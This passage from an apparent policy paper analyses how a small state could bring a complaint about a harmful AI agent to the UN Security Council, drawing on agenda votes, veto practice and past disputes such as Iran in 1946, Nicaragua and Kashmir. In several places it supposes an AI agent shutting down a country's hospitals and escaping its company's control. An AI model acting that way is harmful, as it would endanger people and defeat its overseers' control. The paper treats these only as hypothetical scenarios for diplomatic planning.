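Most of the successful precedents are meetings that the United States wanted and China or Russia opposed. The United States objected to four of the meetings in Sievers and Daws' count, all requested by Russia (two on Ukraine and two on the NATO bombing), and none went ahead as proposed. Russia was an unsympathetic complainant, and a small country would probably do better if an AI agent had shut down its hospitals. Still, these votes give little reason to think that members would readily defy the United States over an agenda.

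The Council has outvoted the United States on other procedural questions. Four times in 1992, it voted ten to one to let the Palestinian observer take part in a meeting. The United States cast the only vote against, while Belgium, France, Hungary and the United Kingdom abstained. The ten votes in support came mostly from developing countries, along with China and Russia. A complaint that only European governments supported would fall well short of the nine votes needed.

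The vote requirement also helped colonial powers. The first agenda votes that prevented a meeting concerned Tunisia in 1952 and Morocco in 1953, both then under French rule. France did not need a veto because too few members voted for the meetings.

### Speakers and adjournment

Opponents who lose the agenda vote can still object to a speaker, whose invitation then also needs nine votes. In October 2020 Russia proposed José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, as a speaker on Syria. Three members voted in favour, six voted against and six abstained, so the meeting continued without him. In December 2024 the head of the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, got eleven votes and could speak even though China and Russia voted against inviting him.

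A state that wants the Council to hear from a former employee of an AI company should therefore propose at least one other speaker. If only one speaker is planned, opponents can defeat the whole agenda by objecting to that person, as they did over Syria in 2018. With two or three speakers, the meeting can still go ahead if one is blocked.

Opponents can also propose an adjournment, but then they need nine votes, so abstentions help the meeting's supporters. In February 2025, France, Britain, Denmark and Greece wanted a one-day delay to a vote on an American draft resolution about Ukraine. They got six votes, with three against and six abstentions, so the Council went ahead with the vote that afternoon.

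### The double veto

The San Francisco Statement left permanent members a way to extend the veto to questions that most of the Council considered procedural. It works in four steps:

1. A member proposes something it considers procedural, such as setting up a subcommittee.
2. A permanent member says that the proposal is not procedural, and the Council votes on that preliminary question.
3. The permanent member votes against treating the proposal as procedural. Under the statement, this vote is itself a veto, so the proposal becomes non-procedural.
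4. The Council votes on the proposal, and the permanent member vetoes it.

The Soviet Union used the double veto in June 1946 to block a text that would have kept General Franco's government in Spain on the Council's agenda. Most members supported the text, but the Soviet Union wanted tougher measures and considered it too weak. In May 1948 it used the double veto to stop a subcommittee from hearing evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, although eight of the Council's eleven members had considered the subcommittee a procedural matter.

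Later presidents of the Council got around the double veto by ruling that a question was procedural. In September 1950 the Council wanted to invite the communist government in Beijing to discuss its complaint that the United States had invaded Taiwan. The Republic of China, which then held China's seat, claimed that it could veto the invitation. The Council's president, Gladwyn Jebb of Britain, ruled that the invitation was procedural, and the Council did not overrule him.

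In September 1959 ten Security Council members voted to set up a subcommittee on Laos, which had complained of aggression by North Vietnam. The Soviet Union voted against it and claimed a veto, but the Council's Italian president ruled that creating a subcommittee was procedural. The subcommittee did its work, although its task was similar to that of the one the Soviet Union had blocked in 1948.

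These rulings were effective because, under the Council's rules, a president's ruling stands unless the Council overrules it, which today takes nine votes. No permanent member appears to have used a double veto successfully since 1948.

The double veto is very unlikely to return for agenda votes. In 2026 Russia and China called the Iran meetings unlawful, but their votes carried no veto and they lost. The risk is greater for a proposal on the border between discussion and action, such as a subcommittee to question an AI company's engineers. The Council's president could rule that the proposal was procedural, but a president from the United States or China might rule the opposite, and supporters would then need nine votes to overturn the ruling. A small state should therefore ask for its meeting first and propose an inquiry separately.

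### How the current members might vote on an AI incident

The Council has not had to vote on whether to hold any of its AI meetings so far. Security Council Report's list contains no vote on AI up to February 2025, and the transcript of the September 2025 debate shows that it opened without one (United Nations, 2025). But those meetings were about AI in general, and a government would have more reason to object to a meeting about a particular system made by one of its own companies.

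The following table is an estimate based on public statements and past votes, not promises. It assumes an AI agent has done serious damage in a small state and the company's home government forces a vote.

| Members until 31 December 2026 | Main evidence | If the company is American | If the company is Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Denmark, Greece | Joint statement on AI in December 2025 | For | For |
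| United Kingdom, Latvia | Both want more safeguards, but both are close US allies | Leaning for | For |
| Pakistan | Wants the Council to take up new technologies, and is close to China | Leaning for | Abstain or against |
| Panama | Has called for international AI rules, but sided with Washington in February 2025 | Uncertain | Leaning for |
| Somalia | Has called for international AI rules, but sided with Washington in February 2025 and abstained on Iran | Uncertain | Uncertain |
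| Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia | Voted for the Iran meetings in 2026 | Uncertain | Leaning for |
| Russia | Doubts that AI belongs in the Council | Abstain or for | Against |
| China | Wants cross-border cooperation on AI | Abstain or for | Against |
| United States | Rejects global governance of AI | Against | For |

A complaint about a Chinese company would probably pass with about eleven votes, much as the Iran agendas did. A complaint about an American company would have about six likely votes and need three more. China and Russia could supply two of them, since both might welcome Washington having to defend an American company. That would make the vote awkward for Latvia and the United Kingdom, which might then abstain.

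Pakistan and Somalia show that a state's speeches on AI reveal little about how it will vote. Pakistan's ambassador told the Council in November 2026 that he supported its interest in new technologies and wanted it to concentrate on practical results, according to *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish news report. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported that his foreign minister had backed a China-led initiative on AI cooperation two months earlier. Somalia's president called for urgent international regulation of AI in September 2025, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate*. Yet in February 2025, Somalia and Panama had been the only members to join the United States in voting against the European request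 for a delay.

The United States might also choose not to force a vote, because it may prefer answering a complaint in the chamber to being seen trying to silence the victim. Despite its doubts about the Council's role, Russia spoke in Latvia's November debate on new technology, as TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes* reported.

On 1 January 2027 Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe will replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia on the Security Council. Austria and Portugal would probably vote like the two departing European members. Kyrgyzstan borders China, and Zimbabwe may remember that China and Russia tried to stop the 2005 meeting on its evictions, so neither seems likely to support a complaint about a Chinese company. Such a complaint could still get nine or ten votes. A complaint about an American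 company would start with only about five votes, and its sponsors would need to win over Trinidad and Tobago and several African members, or rely on China and Russia.

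## Earlier disputes that states took to the Council

A state that takes a stalled dispute to the Security Council can often get a hearing within days, but the hearing rarely settles the dispute. Soviet troops left Iran soon after the Council took up the matter in 1946, and Cambodia and Thailand stopped fighting three days after it met in 2025. In both cases, powerful governments were also applying pressure or offering a deal.

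The table gives the time from the first letter or request to the first meeting. The first three complaints were about permanent members, so they are the best guide to a dispute over an American or Chinese AI system.

| Dispute | Time to a meeting | What the Council adopted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Iran, 1946 | 9 days | Three resolutions | The troops left by May |
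| US attacks on Nicaragua, 1984 | 1 day | Nothing that year, because of a veto | Nicaragua won in court, but the US did not comply |
| US operation in Venezuela, 2026 | 2 days | Nothing in the first month | No follow-up meeting in that month |
| Kashmir, 1948 | 5 days | Resolutions and a commission | A ceasefire a year later, but no settlement |
| Kashmir, 2019 | 3 days | Nothing | India kept its new policy |
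| Ethiopian dam, 2020 | 10 days | Nothing | African Union talks, while Ethiopia filled the dam |
| Ethiopian dam, 2021 | About two weeks | A presidential statement | No binding agreement |
| Cambodia and Thailand, July 2025 | 1 day | No known text | A ceasefire, then new fighting in December |
| Cyberattacks on Georgia, 2020 | Under five weeks | Nothing | US criminal charges seven months later |

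### Iran and the Soviet troops, 1946

Iran brought the Council its first complaint on 19 January 1946, two days after the Council first met. Soviet troops had been in northern Iran since 1941. Under a 1942 treaty, they had to leave within six months of the war's end, by 2 March 1946. They had stopped Iranian forces from entering the north, where Soviet-backed separatists had set up two governments, according to Azad (2025). In Iran's letter, Taqizadeh (1946) offered the Council a full statement of the facts and a copy of the treaty.

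The letter was on the agenda on 28 January, as the UN Security Council's *Third Meeting* (1946) records. Two days later the Council asked Iran and the Soviet Union to negotiate and report the results. Soviet troops were still in Iran after the deadline for their withdrawal, and Iran wrote to the Council again on 18 March. The Soviet Union wanted the Council to wait until April. When most members refused, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, walked out.

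On 29 March, with the Soviet delegate absent, the Council asked the Secretary-General to find out whether the troop withdrawal that Moscow had just promised depended on Iran signing other agreements. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 4 April 1946* (1946) shows that he had five days to report back. The Council then put off further discussion until 6 May, by which time the Soviet troops were supposed to be gone.

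The Council members were right to be suspicious, because on 4 April 1946 Iran's prime minister had agreed to set up a joint oil company with the Soviet Union if Iran's parliament approved. Iran withdrew its complaint on 15 April, but eight of the eleven members voted against dropping the case. On 8 May, *Security Council resolution 5 (1946)* gave Iran more time to check that all the Soviet troops had left. Ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union did not vote. Later that month Iran reported that the troops had gone.

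The Council probably helped by publicising the missed deadline and returning to it on fixed dates. However, the Soviet Union also expected an oil agreement, and Azad describes heavy American pressure. These causes are hard to separate, but three mild resolutions alone would probably not have been enough. Iran's parliament rejected the oil agreement in 1947, after the troops had left.

Poland, then close to Moscow, told the Council in May that others had used the Iranian question to create trouble, according to a US State Department telegram (1946). Poland was not neutral, but Iran did lose some control over its complaint, because once the Council had taken up the case, its members could keep it going for their own reasons.

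### Nicaragua and the United States, 1984 to 1986

In early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaragua's harbours, and the mines damaged several foreign ships. The United States was also arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. On 29 March Nicaragua, then an elected member of the Council, asked for a meeting, and the Council met the next day.

The United States vetoed the resulting draft on 4 April, and Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 9 April. Over the next two and a half years the dispute moved between the Council, the Court and the General Assembly.

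| Date | Body | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 1984 | Security Council | Condemning the attacks and the mining | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed |
| 10 May 1985 | Security Council | Calling for renewed talks (resolution 562) | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 27 June 1986 | International Court of Justice | Main findings against the United States | 12 | 3 | – | Binding judgment |
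| 31 July 1986 | Security Council | Complying with the judgment | 11 | 1 | 3 | Vetoed |
| 28 October 1986 | Security Council | Complying with the judgment | 11 | 1 | 3 | Vetoed |
| 3 November 1986 | General Assembly | Complying with the judgment (resolution 41/31) | 94 | 3 | 47 | Adopted |

The Council was able to adopt the resolution unanimously in May 1985 because it voted on the draft in parts. The United States had just imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, and it vetoed the paragraphs that criticised the embargo. It accepted the rest, which reaffirmed Nicaragua's right to choose its own political system and called on both governments to resume talks. Voting in parts can therefore get the less contentious parts of a text adopted, though Nicaragua lost the paragraphs that mattered most to it.

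The International Court of Justice held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States had stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, arguing that the Court had no jurisdiction. Article 94 of the Charter lets a state that wins a case ask the Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States could veto any decision to do so.

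On 10 April 1984 the Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining, and in October Congress cut off military aid to the Contras. But by then American newspapers had reported the CIA's role, and senators were angry that the agency had not properly informed them. The Council's debate may have added to the embarrassment, but it was probably a minor cause of these decisions. In 1986, the year of the judgment, Congress approved 100 million dollars for the Contras.

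The war wound down after Central American presidents agreed on a peace plan in August 1987. Nicaragua's new government, elected in 1990, dropped the case the following year. The United States never paid the compensation, even though Nicaragua had won a clear legal ruling and the support of a large majority in the Assembly.

Part of the judgment would also cause difficulties in an AI case. The Court held that funding, arming and training the Contras did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. That would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" over the particular operations. A government that merely lets an AI company operate has much less control over what the company's agents do. A victim would therefore find it easier to argue that the host government had failed to take reasonable precautions than that it had carried out the attack.

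### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces struck targets in Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face criminal charges. Colombia, which had joined the Council two days earlier, asked for an emergency meeting. Venezuela also wrote to the Council that day, and China and Russia supported the request, according to Security Council Report's *Venezuela* (2026). The Council met in public on 5 January under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security".

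The Council promptly heard both the complainants and the United States. The United States was able to propose a civil-society speaker, as were China and Russia. UNifeed's *UN / VENEZUELA UNITED STATES* (2026) reported that Ambassador Michael Waltz said the world's largest energy reserves could not stay "under the control of adversaries of the United States". His statement is in the public record, and Venezuela can quote it as evidence of a motive other than fighting drug trafficking.

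The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American allies also criticised the operation, though sometimes indirectly. France said it violated the principle against using force. Denmark repeated Guterres's warning about a "dangerous precedent" but did not say outright that the United States had broken the law. Both had spoken more cautiously about Venezuela in 2025. The size of the operation, or perhaps the need to speak about it in public, seems to have drawn somewhat stronger criticism.

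The Council did nothing more for at least a month. By 1 February, no member had proposed a text or a follow-up meeting, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and nobody had taken the matter to the General Assembly. Even before the operation, the United States had opposed a mild presidential statement that Russia drafted in October 2025, and Russia withdrew it. The draft apparently named neither Venezuela nor the United States, and mostly repeated what members had already said in public.

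Governments used to be more willing to force a veto. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, elected members of the Council put critical resolutions to a vote, and the United States vetoed them. The General Assembly then adopted similar texts, by 108 votes to 9 on Grenada and 75 to 20 on Panama. Those votes did not reverse either invasion, but they showed how many governments objected.

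Each possible sponsor had a reason to hold back in 2026. Analysts told Security Council Report that some European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine. China and Russia were unlikely to act unless Venezuela asked, and its new leadership had to deal with Washington. Colombia's president spoke to Donald Trump by phone three days after the meeting and received an invitation to the White House. It may therefore be easier to find a government that will request a meeting about an American AI company than one that will still be pressing the complaint a month later.

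The Stimson Center noted that cyber operations reportedly supported the American raid in Venezuela, which gives the case a small technical connection to AI incidents. But the Council was dealing with a military attack that the United States openly acknowledged. An AI complaint could easily get less attention, particularly if nobody died.

### Kashmir, 1948 and 2019

India wrote to the Council on 1 January 1948, after talks with Pakistan had failed to stop the fighting in Kashmir. Fighters from Pakistan had entered the territory in October 1947, and its ruler had then joined it to India. India cited Article 35 and asked the Council to tell Pakistan to stop helping the fighters. The Council put the complaint on its agenda on 6 January and heard both sides from 15 January.

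Pakistan denied the charge and made several of its own, including complaints about India's treatment of Muslims. On 22 January the Council changed the agenda item from "Jammu and Kashmir question" to "India-Pakistan question". India had come to the Council as the victim of an attack and was now one of two parties to a much wider dispute.

The Council did more to mediate over Kashmir than in any of the later disputes in the table. It set up a commission, which travelled to the region and worked out terms for a ceasefire. In April 1948 the Council recommended that outside fighters leave, that India reduce its forces and that the people of Kashmir vote on which country to join. A ceasefire began on 1 January 1949, a year after India's letter, and UN military observers have been there since. The vote never took place because the two governments could not agree on how to withdraw their forces.

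The commission deserves some credit for the ceasefire, since both governments accepted terms it had written. The governments also had military reasons to stop, as neither could easily take the rest of the territory. India came to regret going to the UN. Since a 1972 agreement with Pakistan, it has insisted that the two countries settle Kashmir between themselves.

In August 2019 India ended the special autonomy of the part of Kashmir it governed. Pakistan, which was not on the Council, wrote on 13 August to ask for a meeting. China asked for closed consultations, and members held them on 16 August. This was the first Council discussion devoted to Kashmir in decades, and members did not agree on a statement.

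The Chinese and Pakistani ambassadors gave reporters their own accounts afterwards. India's ambassador complained that they were presenting national views as those of the international community. China raised Kashmir again in 2020, and the Council again adopted nothing. Pakistan could say that Kashmir was not purely an internal Indian matter, but India did not restore the region's autonomy.

A permanent member's support can get a government a hearing, but little else. Closed consultations let each side give the public its own version of what members said. A state that accepts a closed format for an AI complaint should agree beforehand on who will speak to reporters, and preferably on a few sentences that several members are willing to repeat.

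### The Ethiopian dam, 2020 and 2021

The dispute over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam resembles a dispute about frontier AI development more closely than a border war does. Ethiopia was building the dam on its own territory to produce electricity. Egypt and Sudan, downstream on the Nile, feared that it would reduce their water supply or cause floods. Egypt wanted a binding agreement before Ethiopia filled the reservoir, but talks brokered by the United States and the World Bank broke down in February 2020.

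Egypt wrote to the Council on 19 June 2020 about the dam Ethiopia was building on the Blue Nile. On 26 June, African leaders agreed that the African Union would lead new talks. Egypt's letter may have encouraged them to act, because Ethiopia and several other African governments wanted to keep the dispute within the African Union. At the request of the United States, the Council held a public meeting by video on 29 June, where members mostly supported those talks. In July, Ethiopia announced that it had completed the first year's filling of the reservoir.

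Egypt and Sudan went back to the Council in 2021. Tunisia, an elected member, drafted a resolution calling for a binding agreement within six months and for Ethiopia to stop filling the reservoir in the meantime. The Council met on 8 July but never voted on the draft. Ethiopia had already begun the second filling and finished it later that month.

On 15 September the Council instead adopted a presidential statement encouraging the three countries to resume African Union talks and reach a binding agreement "within a reasonable time frame". The statement omitted Tunisia's six-month deadline and the demand to stop filling. The Council added that it set no precedent for other disputes over shared rivers, which reassured members concerned about their own.

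Ethiopia still objected, saying that water and development were outside the Council's mandate. In September 2025, Ethiopia opened the dam without the agreement that Egypt and Sudan wanted. The African Union had given the Council a respectable reason not to intervene, but it had no power to make Ethiopia delay the opening.

A state that hosts an AI company could argue, much as Ethiopia did, that the work is lawful, takes place on its own territory and promises economic benefits. Development could also continue during negotiations. A state that fears a new AI system therefore has more to gain from asking for a specific precaution before release, such as an independent test, than from asking for open-ended negotiations.

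### Cambodia and Thailand, 2025

Fighting broke out on the border between Cambodia and Thailand on 24 July 2025, after two months of rising tension. That day Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked the Council for an urgent meeting to stop what he called Thai aggression (Keo, 2025, *Letter dated 24 July 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Cambodia*). Thailand also wrote to the Council but did not ask for a meeting. It has long preferred to deal with Cambodia directly, according to Security Council Report's *Cambodia-Thailand Border Clashes* (2025).

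Pakistan, which held the Council presidency, arranged a private meeting for the following afternoon that Thailand and Cambodia could both attend. Thailand's ambassador blamed Cambodia for the fighting, showed members photographs of civilian casualties and accused Cambodia of trying to "internationalise the issue" for political ends. The Standard's *Full Statement* (2025) printed his speech, so Thailand's account appeared in the press even though the meeting was closed.

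Thailand's foreign minister said afterwards that members had called for restraint and supported the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which both countries belong. Bangkok Tribune's *Border clashes between Thailand and Cambodia* (2025) reported that he also claimed members had said the fighting was not a threat to international peace. This is one party's account of a private meeting, so it needs some caution, but it shows how a government can use a closed discussion to weaken a complaint.

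The two countries announced a ceasefire on 28 July. Reuters' *Trump's call broke deadlock in Thailand-Cambodia border crisis* (2025), based on interviews with four people from both sides, credits President Trump's intervention rather than the Council. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN, had offered to host talks, and Cambodia had accepted. Thailand held out until Trump called its acting prime minister on 26 July. Trump said he would not continue tariff negotiations with either country until the fighting ended. Thailand then proposed meeting in Malaysia because it wanted to keep the dispute regional.

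The Reuters account does not credit the Council with any part in the breakthrough. CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports that some American officials regarded Malaysia's prime minister as the lead mediator, and says only that Trump's threat "may have" helped. The Council's meeting perhaps made it a little harder for Thailand to keep refusing, but the evidence that the telephone call mattered is much stronger.

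The agreement called for an immediate ceasefire and a meeting of military commanders the next morning, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Malaysia offered to coordinate observers. But heavy fighting resumed in December, and Cambodia wrote to the Council again on the 10th (The Star, *Cambodia takes Thailand border conflict to UN Security Council, seeks urgent intervention*, 2025). It is unclear whether the Council met in response. ASEAN (2025) urged both governments to carry out their earlier agreements, and they reached a new ceasefire through their joint border committee on 27 December.

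Thailand still objects to Cambodia raising the dispute at the UN. In May 2026 the Thai foreign minister said the Council was not the right place for bilateral discussions, according to The Nation's *Sihasak tells UNSC Thailand never claimed others' land*. Thailand preferred bilateral talks long before Cambodia's appeals, which clearly irritate it. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Urges Peaceful Resolution and Trust-Building in Border Dispute with Thailand* (2026) reported that in September Cambodia itself told the General Assembly it wanted to settle the dispute through dialogue, existing bilateral agreements and international law.

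### The cyberattacks on Georgia

The closest technical precedent for an AI complaint is the cyberattack on Georgia of 28 October 2019, when hackers defaced thousands of Georgian websites, including government and court sites, and interrupted several national broadcasters. Georgia had to show who was responsible, as the victim of an AI agent would.

In February 2020, before the Council discussed the cyber-attacks on Georgia, the United Kingdom, the United States and other partners of Georgia blamed them on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020), Britain's cyber security agency first assessed that the GRU was "almost certainly" responsible, meaning a probability of at least 95 per cent. Ministers then considered the wider context and made a political judgement that Russia was responsible.

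The British announcement named the GRU unit involved but did not include the technical evidence. Australia announced its own finding on 21 February after consulting its partners (Australian government, *Attribution of malicious cyber activity in Georgia by Russian Military Intelligence*, 2020). At least eight European states joined the condemnation (Civil.ge, *UK, U.S. Condemn Russia over Georgia Cyberattack*, 2020). Their support made the accusation harder to dismiss politically, though several may have relied on the same intelligence.

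In February 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about a cyber attack on the country. On 5 March Estonia, with British and American support, raised the attack under "any other business", according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our March Forecast* (2020). Georgia was not in the room, and the Council did not test the evidence or adopt a finding. Afterwards Estonia, Britain and the United States read reporters a joint statement that blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia called the accusation "unfounded and politically driven", according to AP's *US, UK and Estonia Accuse Russia of Cyber Attack on Georgia*.

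Estonia's UN mission said the discussion of the cyberattack on Georgia was the first time the Council had officially discussed cyberattacks as a separate issue, according to Civil.ge's *At UN Security Council, Estonia, UK, U.S. Condemn Russian Cyberattack on Georgia* (2020). Chatham House's *Estonia's Crucial Role in Tackling Growing Cyber Threats* (2020) credited Estonia with helping to set a precedent for bringing such accusations to the Council. That seems fair, though it set no precedent for getting the Council to agree with them.

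In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over attacks in several countries, including the defacement of Georgian websites. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) thanks the Georgian authorities for their help and does not mention the Council. There is no sign that the earlier Council discussion caused the charges. The United States had promised Georgia technical help before that discussion.

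The case advanced cyber security as a Council topic more than it advanced Georgia's complaint. An Estonian account published by ICDS (2020), a think tank in Tallinn, calls the March discussion "a critical starting point". In May 2020 Estonia hosted a nearly five-hour Arria-formula meeting on cyber stability. *UN Security Council meeting highlights the cyber peace and security challenges* (Pytlak, 2020) describes it as the second on that subject. In June 2021 Estonia chaired the Council's first formal meeting on cyber security. Estonia had campaigned on this issue to win its Council seat, so it would probably have pursued the subject anyway, but the attack gave it a concrete example.

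An AI incident could be easier to attribute than the attack on Georgia, because the AI company may have logs of what its agent did and may admit that the agent escaped. But if the company is American, a small state may not get the help that American intelligence agencies gave Georgia. The state should find other technical partners and ask each to say separately how confident it is and what evidence it has seen, since independent findings by two governments would carry more weight than ten endorsements of the same report.

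### What made a referral work

Complainants did best when someone outside the Council could give the other side a reason to change course. The Soviet Union expected oil from Iran, and Thailand had a trade deal to protect. A small state preparing an AI complaint therefore needs to know what the host government or the company wants from it or its friends, such as market access or cooperation on an investigation, which may matter more than a well-written speech.

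The Council itself seriously mediated only one dispute, Kashmir in 1948. Neither India nor Pakistan was a permanent member, and both were willing to work with a UN commission. A similar commission of engineers and diplomats could be useful after an AI incident, but if the host state were the United States or China, it could veto the commission. The victim state would have a better chance if it first persuaded the host to accept a joint investigation and then asked the Council to support their agreement.

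The Council tended to send a dispute elsewhere when another organisation was already handling it. Ethiopia and Egypt both belonged to the African Union, and Cambodia and Thailand to ASEAN. A Pacific or African state harmed by an American AI system has no equivalent regional body that includes the United States, so Council members would more likely suggest bilateral talks, the General Assembly or the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel could explain the danger but could not mediate between two governments.

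It is harder to show that going to the Council hardened positions, because India, Ethiopia and Thailand, which all objected to outside involvement, might have refused concessions anyway. The clearer drawback is that the complainant loses control of its complaint. Pakistan widened India's complaint in 1948, and the Council refused to drop Iran's in 1946. A government that complains about one AI agent should expect questions about its own cyber operations, weak computer security and other embarrassing matters.

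The complainant may also give up first. Iran withdrew its complaint while negotiating with the Soviet Union, a new government in Nicaragua dropped its case, and Venezuela's new leadership had reasons to stay quiet. These governments still had to live with a much stronger opponent after the diplomacy ended. A small state that depends on American or Chinese AI services would face similar pressure, so it should decide beforehand what concession it would accept for dropping its complaint.

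Fixed dates strengthened the Iranian case. In 1946 the Soviet Union had to explain why it had missed a treaty deadline, and the Council set further dates for reports. The 2021 statement on the Ethiopian dam had no such date. A state with an AI complaint will probably have no treaty deadline to cite, and a host state with a veto could block a resolution that set a deadline. But the complaining state's sponsor on the Council can request a second meeting a month later, which the host cannot veto, and ask whether the company has handed over the logs.

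## What the veto blocks in a resolution on AI

A Council resolution on AI will fail if the United States or China votes against it, even if it only makes recommendations. The two governments might allow a resolution on sharing information about AI incidents, but they would almost certainly block one that limited how their companies train AI models.

### One draft, five results

Suppose Council members friendly to a small state propose a draft resolution with one binding duty. A government that learns that an AI system developed on its territory has caused serious harm abroad would have to notify the affected states within 72 hours. The table shows what would happen to the draft under different votes.

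| For | Against | Abstained | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 | Fails | The United States vetoes it |
| 14 | 1 (Panama) | 0 | Passes | Panama has no veto |
| 13 | 0 | 2 (United States and China) | Passes | An abstention is not a veto |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails | It is one vote short |
| 8 | 1 (United States) | 6 | Fails | It is one vote short, so the American vote does not count as a veto |

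If the vote were 13–0–2, with the United States and China abstaining, the duty would still bind both. South Africa challenged the practice of not counting abstentions as vetoes at the International Court of Justice. It argued that a 1970 Council resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained, but the Court rejected the argument in its 1971 opinion on Namibia.

Permanent members sometimes abstain on resolutions they dislike instead of vetoing them. In March 2026 the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to Dunya News' *UN fails to pass Bahrain-led measure on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

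The last row of the table describes an outcome that the United States might prefer to a veto. In December 2014, a Jordanian draft on Palestinian statehood got eight votes, with the United States and Australia against and five members abstaining. The draft fell one vote short of the nine it needed, so the United States defeated it without formally casting a veto. In an AI case, American diplomats could likewise ask friendly governments to abstain. If enough did, the sponsors could not say that a veto alone had stopped them.

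### How the veto changes drafts before a vote

Many drafts never reach a vote. Wang (2025) describes in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* how sponsors learn in private that a permanent member will veto their text, then drop it or remove the wording that member dislikes. Nobody can count these cases reliably, so published veto totals understate the veto's influence.

Bahrain's draft on the Strait of Hormuz shows how far sponsors may go to avoid a veto. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran largely blocked the strait. Bahrain, an elected member, wanted the Council to authorise states to reopen the strait by "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for permission to use force.

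France, Russia and China objected. Bahrain first specified that any action had to be defensive, which seemed to satisfy France, and later removed the authorisation of force. According to Hindustan Times' *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, the final text only "strongly encourages" states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting merchant ships. It also demands that Iran stop attacking shipping.

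China and Russia vetoed it anyway on 7 April. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Colombia abstained. China's ambassador said the draft did not deal with the conflict's root causes, and Russia's ambassador objected that it presented Iran as the only source of instability, according to Capital FM's *UN Security Council fails to adopt Bahrain-backed Strait of Hormuz Resolution* (2026). The two governments planned to propose a text of their own.

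Bahrain had given up the strongest verb in its draft, but China and Russia also objected to the draft's account of who was to blame. Sponsors of an AI resolution could make the same mistake by weakening a duty on the United States while keeping a paragraph that blames an American company. They would do better to ask each permanent member early which sentences would make it vote against the text. The answers may not be honest, but asking takes less time than two weeks of concessions that change no votes.

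Sponsors sometimes want a vote even when they expect a veto, because a veto forces the government that cast it to defend its position in public and leads to a debate in the General Assembly.

### How often the permanent members use it

Wang, who heads a think tank in Beijing, counts 323 vetoes up to autumn 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 159 of them, the United States 93, the United Kingdom 32, China 21 and France 18. Wang counts each country's vote separately, so a draft vetoed by two countries adds two to the total. Other lists give different totals, partly because compilers disagree about whether to include votes on amendments and single paragraphs.

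China and Russia have since vetoed at least two more drafts together, which makes the total at least 327. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since December 1989.

| Date | Subject | Who vetoed | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | European amendments to an American resolution on Ukraine | Russia | Varied by amendment |
| 4 June 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | United States | 14 to 1 |
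| 18 September 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | United States | 14 to 1 |
| 7 April 2026 | Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | China and Russia | 11 to 2 |
| September 2026 | Experts monitoring sanctions on Iran | China and Russia | 11 to 2 |

In both Gaza votes, the United States voted against every other member of the Council, including Britain and France. A 14–1 vote on AI would embarrass the United States, but embarrassment alone has not changed its vote before.

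### Two vetoes on dangerous technology

Russia cast two vetoes in spring 2024 that are closely relevant to AI, because one concerned a rule about a new weapon and the other monitoring.

**Nuclear weapons in space.** In February 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. The United States and Japan then drafted a resolution affirming that states must not put nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans. The draft also called on states not to develop weapons of mass destruction designed for orbit. On 24 April, thirteen members voted for the draft, Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

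Russia said it already respected the ban and called the draft a political manoeuvre. It wanted the Council to oppose weapons of every kind in space. Its own draft failed without a veto in May, with seven votes in favour, seven against and one abstention.

A government may veto a rule it says it already follows if it sees the text as an accusation. The United States could veto a draft on AI incidents for this reason, particularly soon after an accident at an American company. An opponent could also demand that a narrow draft cover all military uses of AI, which sounds more ambitious but would make agreement much harder.

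**Sanctions on North Korea.** In 2009 the Council set up a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate regularly. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves. The panel had been investigating reported North Korean arms transfers to Russia.

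The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date. A permanent member can therefore end monitoring by vetoing its renewal, but it cannot lift an open-ended measure by itself. Anyone designing a Council body on AI would want to avoid an annual mandate, though a sceptical permanent member might insist on one as a condition for abstaining.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own team to monitor the North Korea sanctions. It can publish its findings, but it lacks the official authority of the UN panel it replaced. A group of small states could similarly track AI incidents without the Council's approval, but they would depend on what companies and host governments chose to disclose.

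### Three strengths of text

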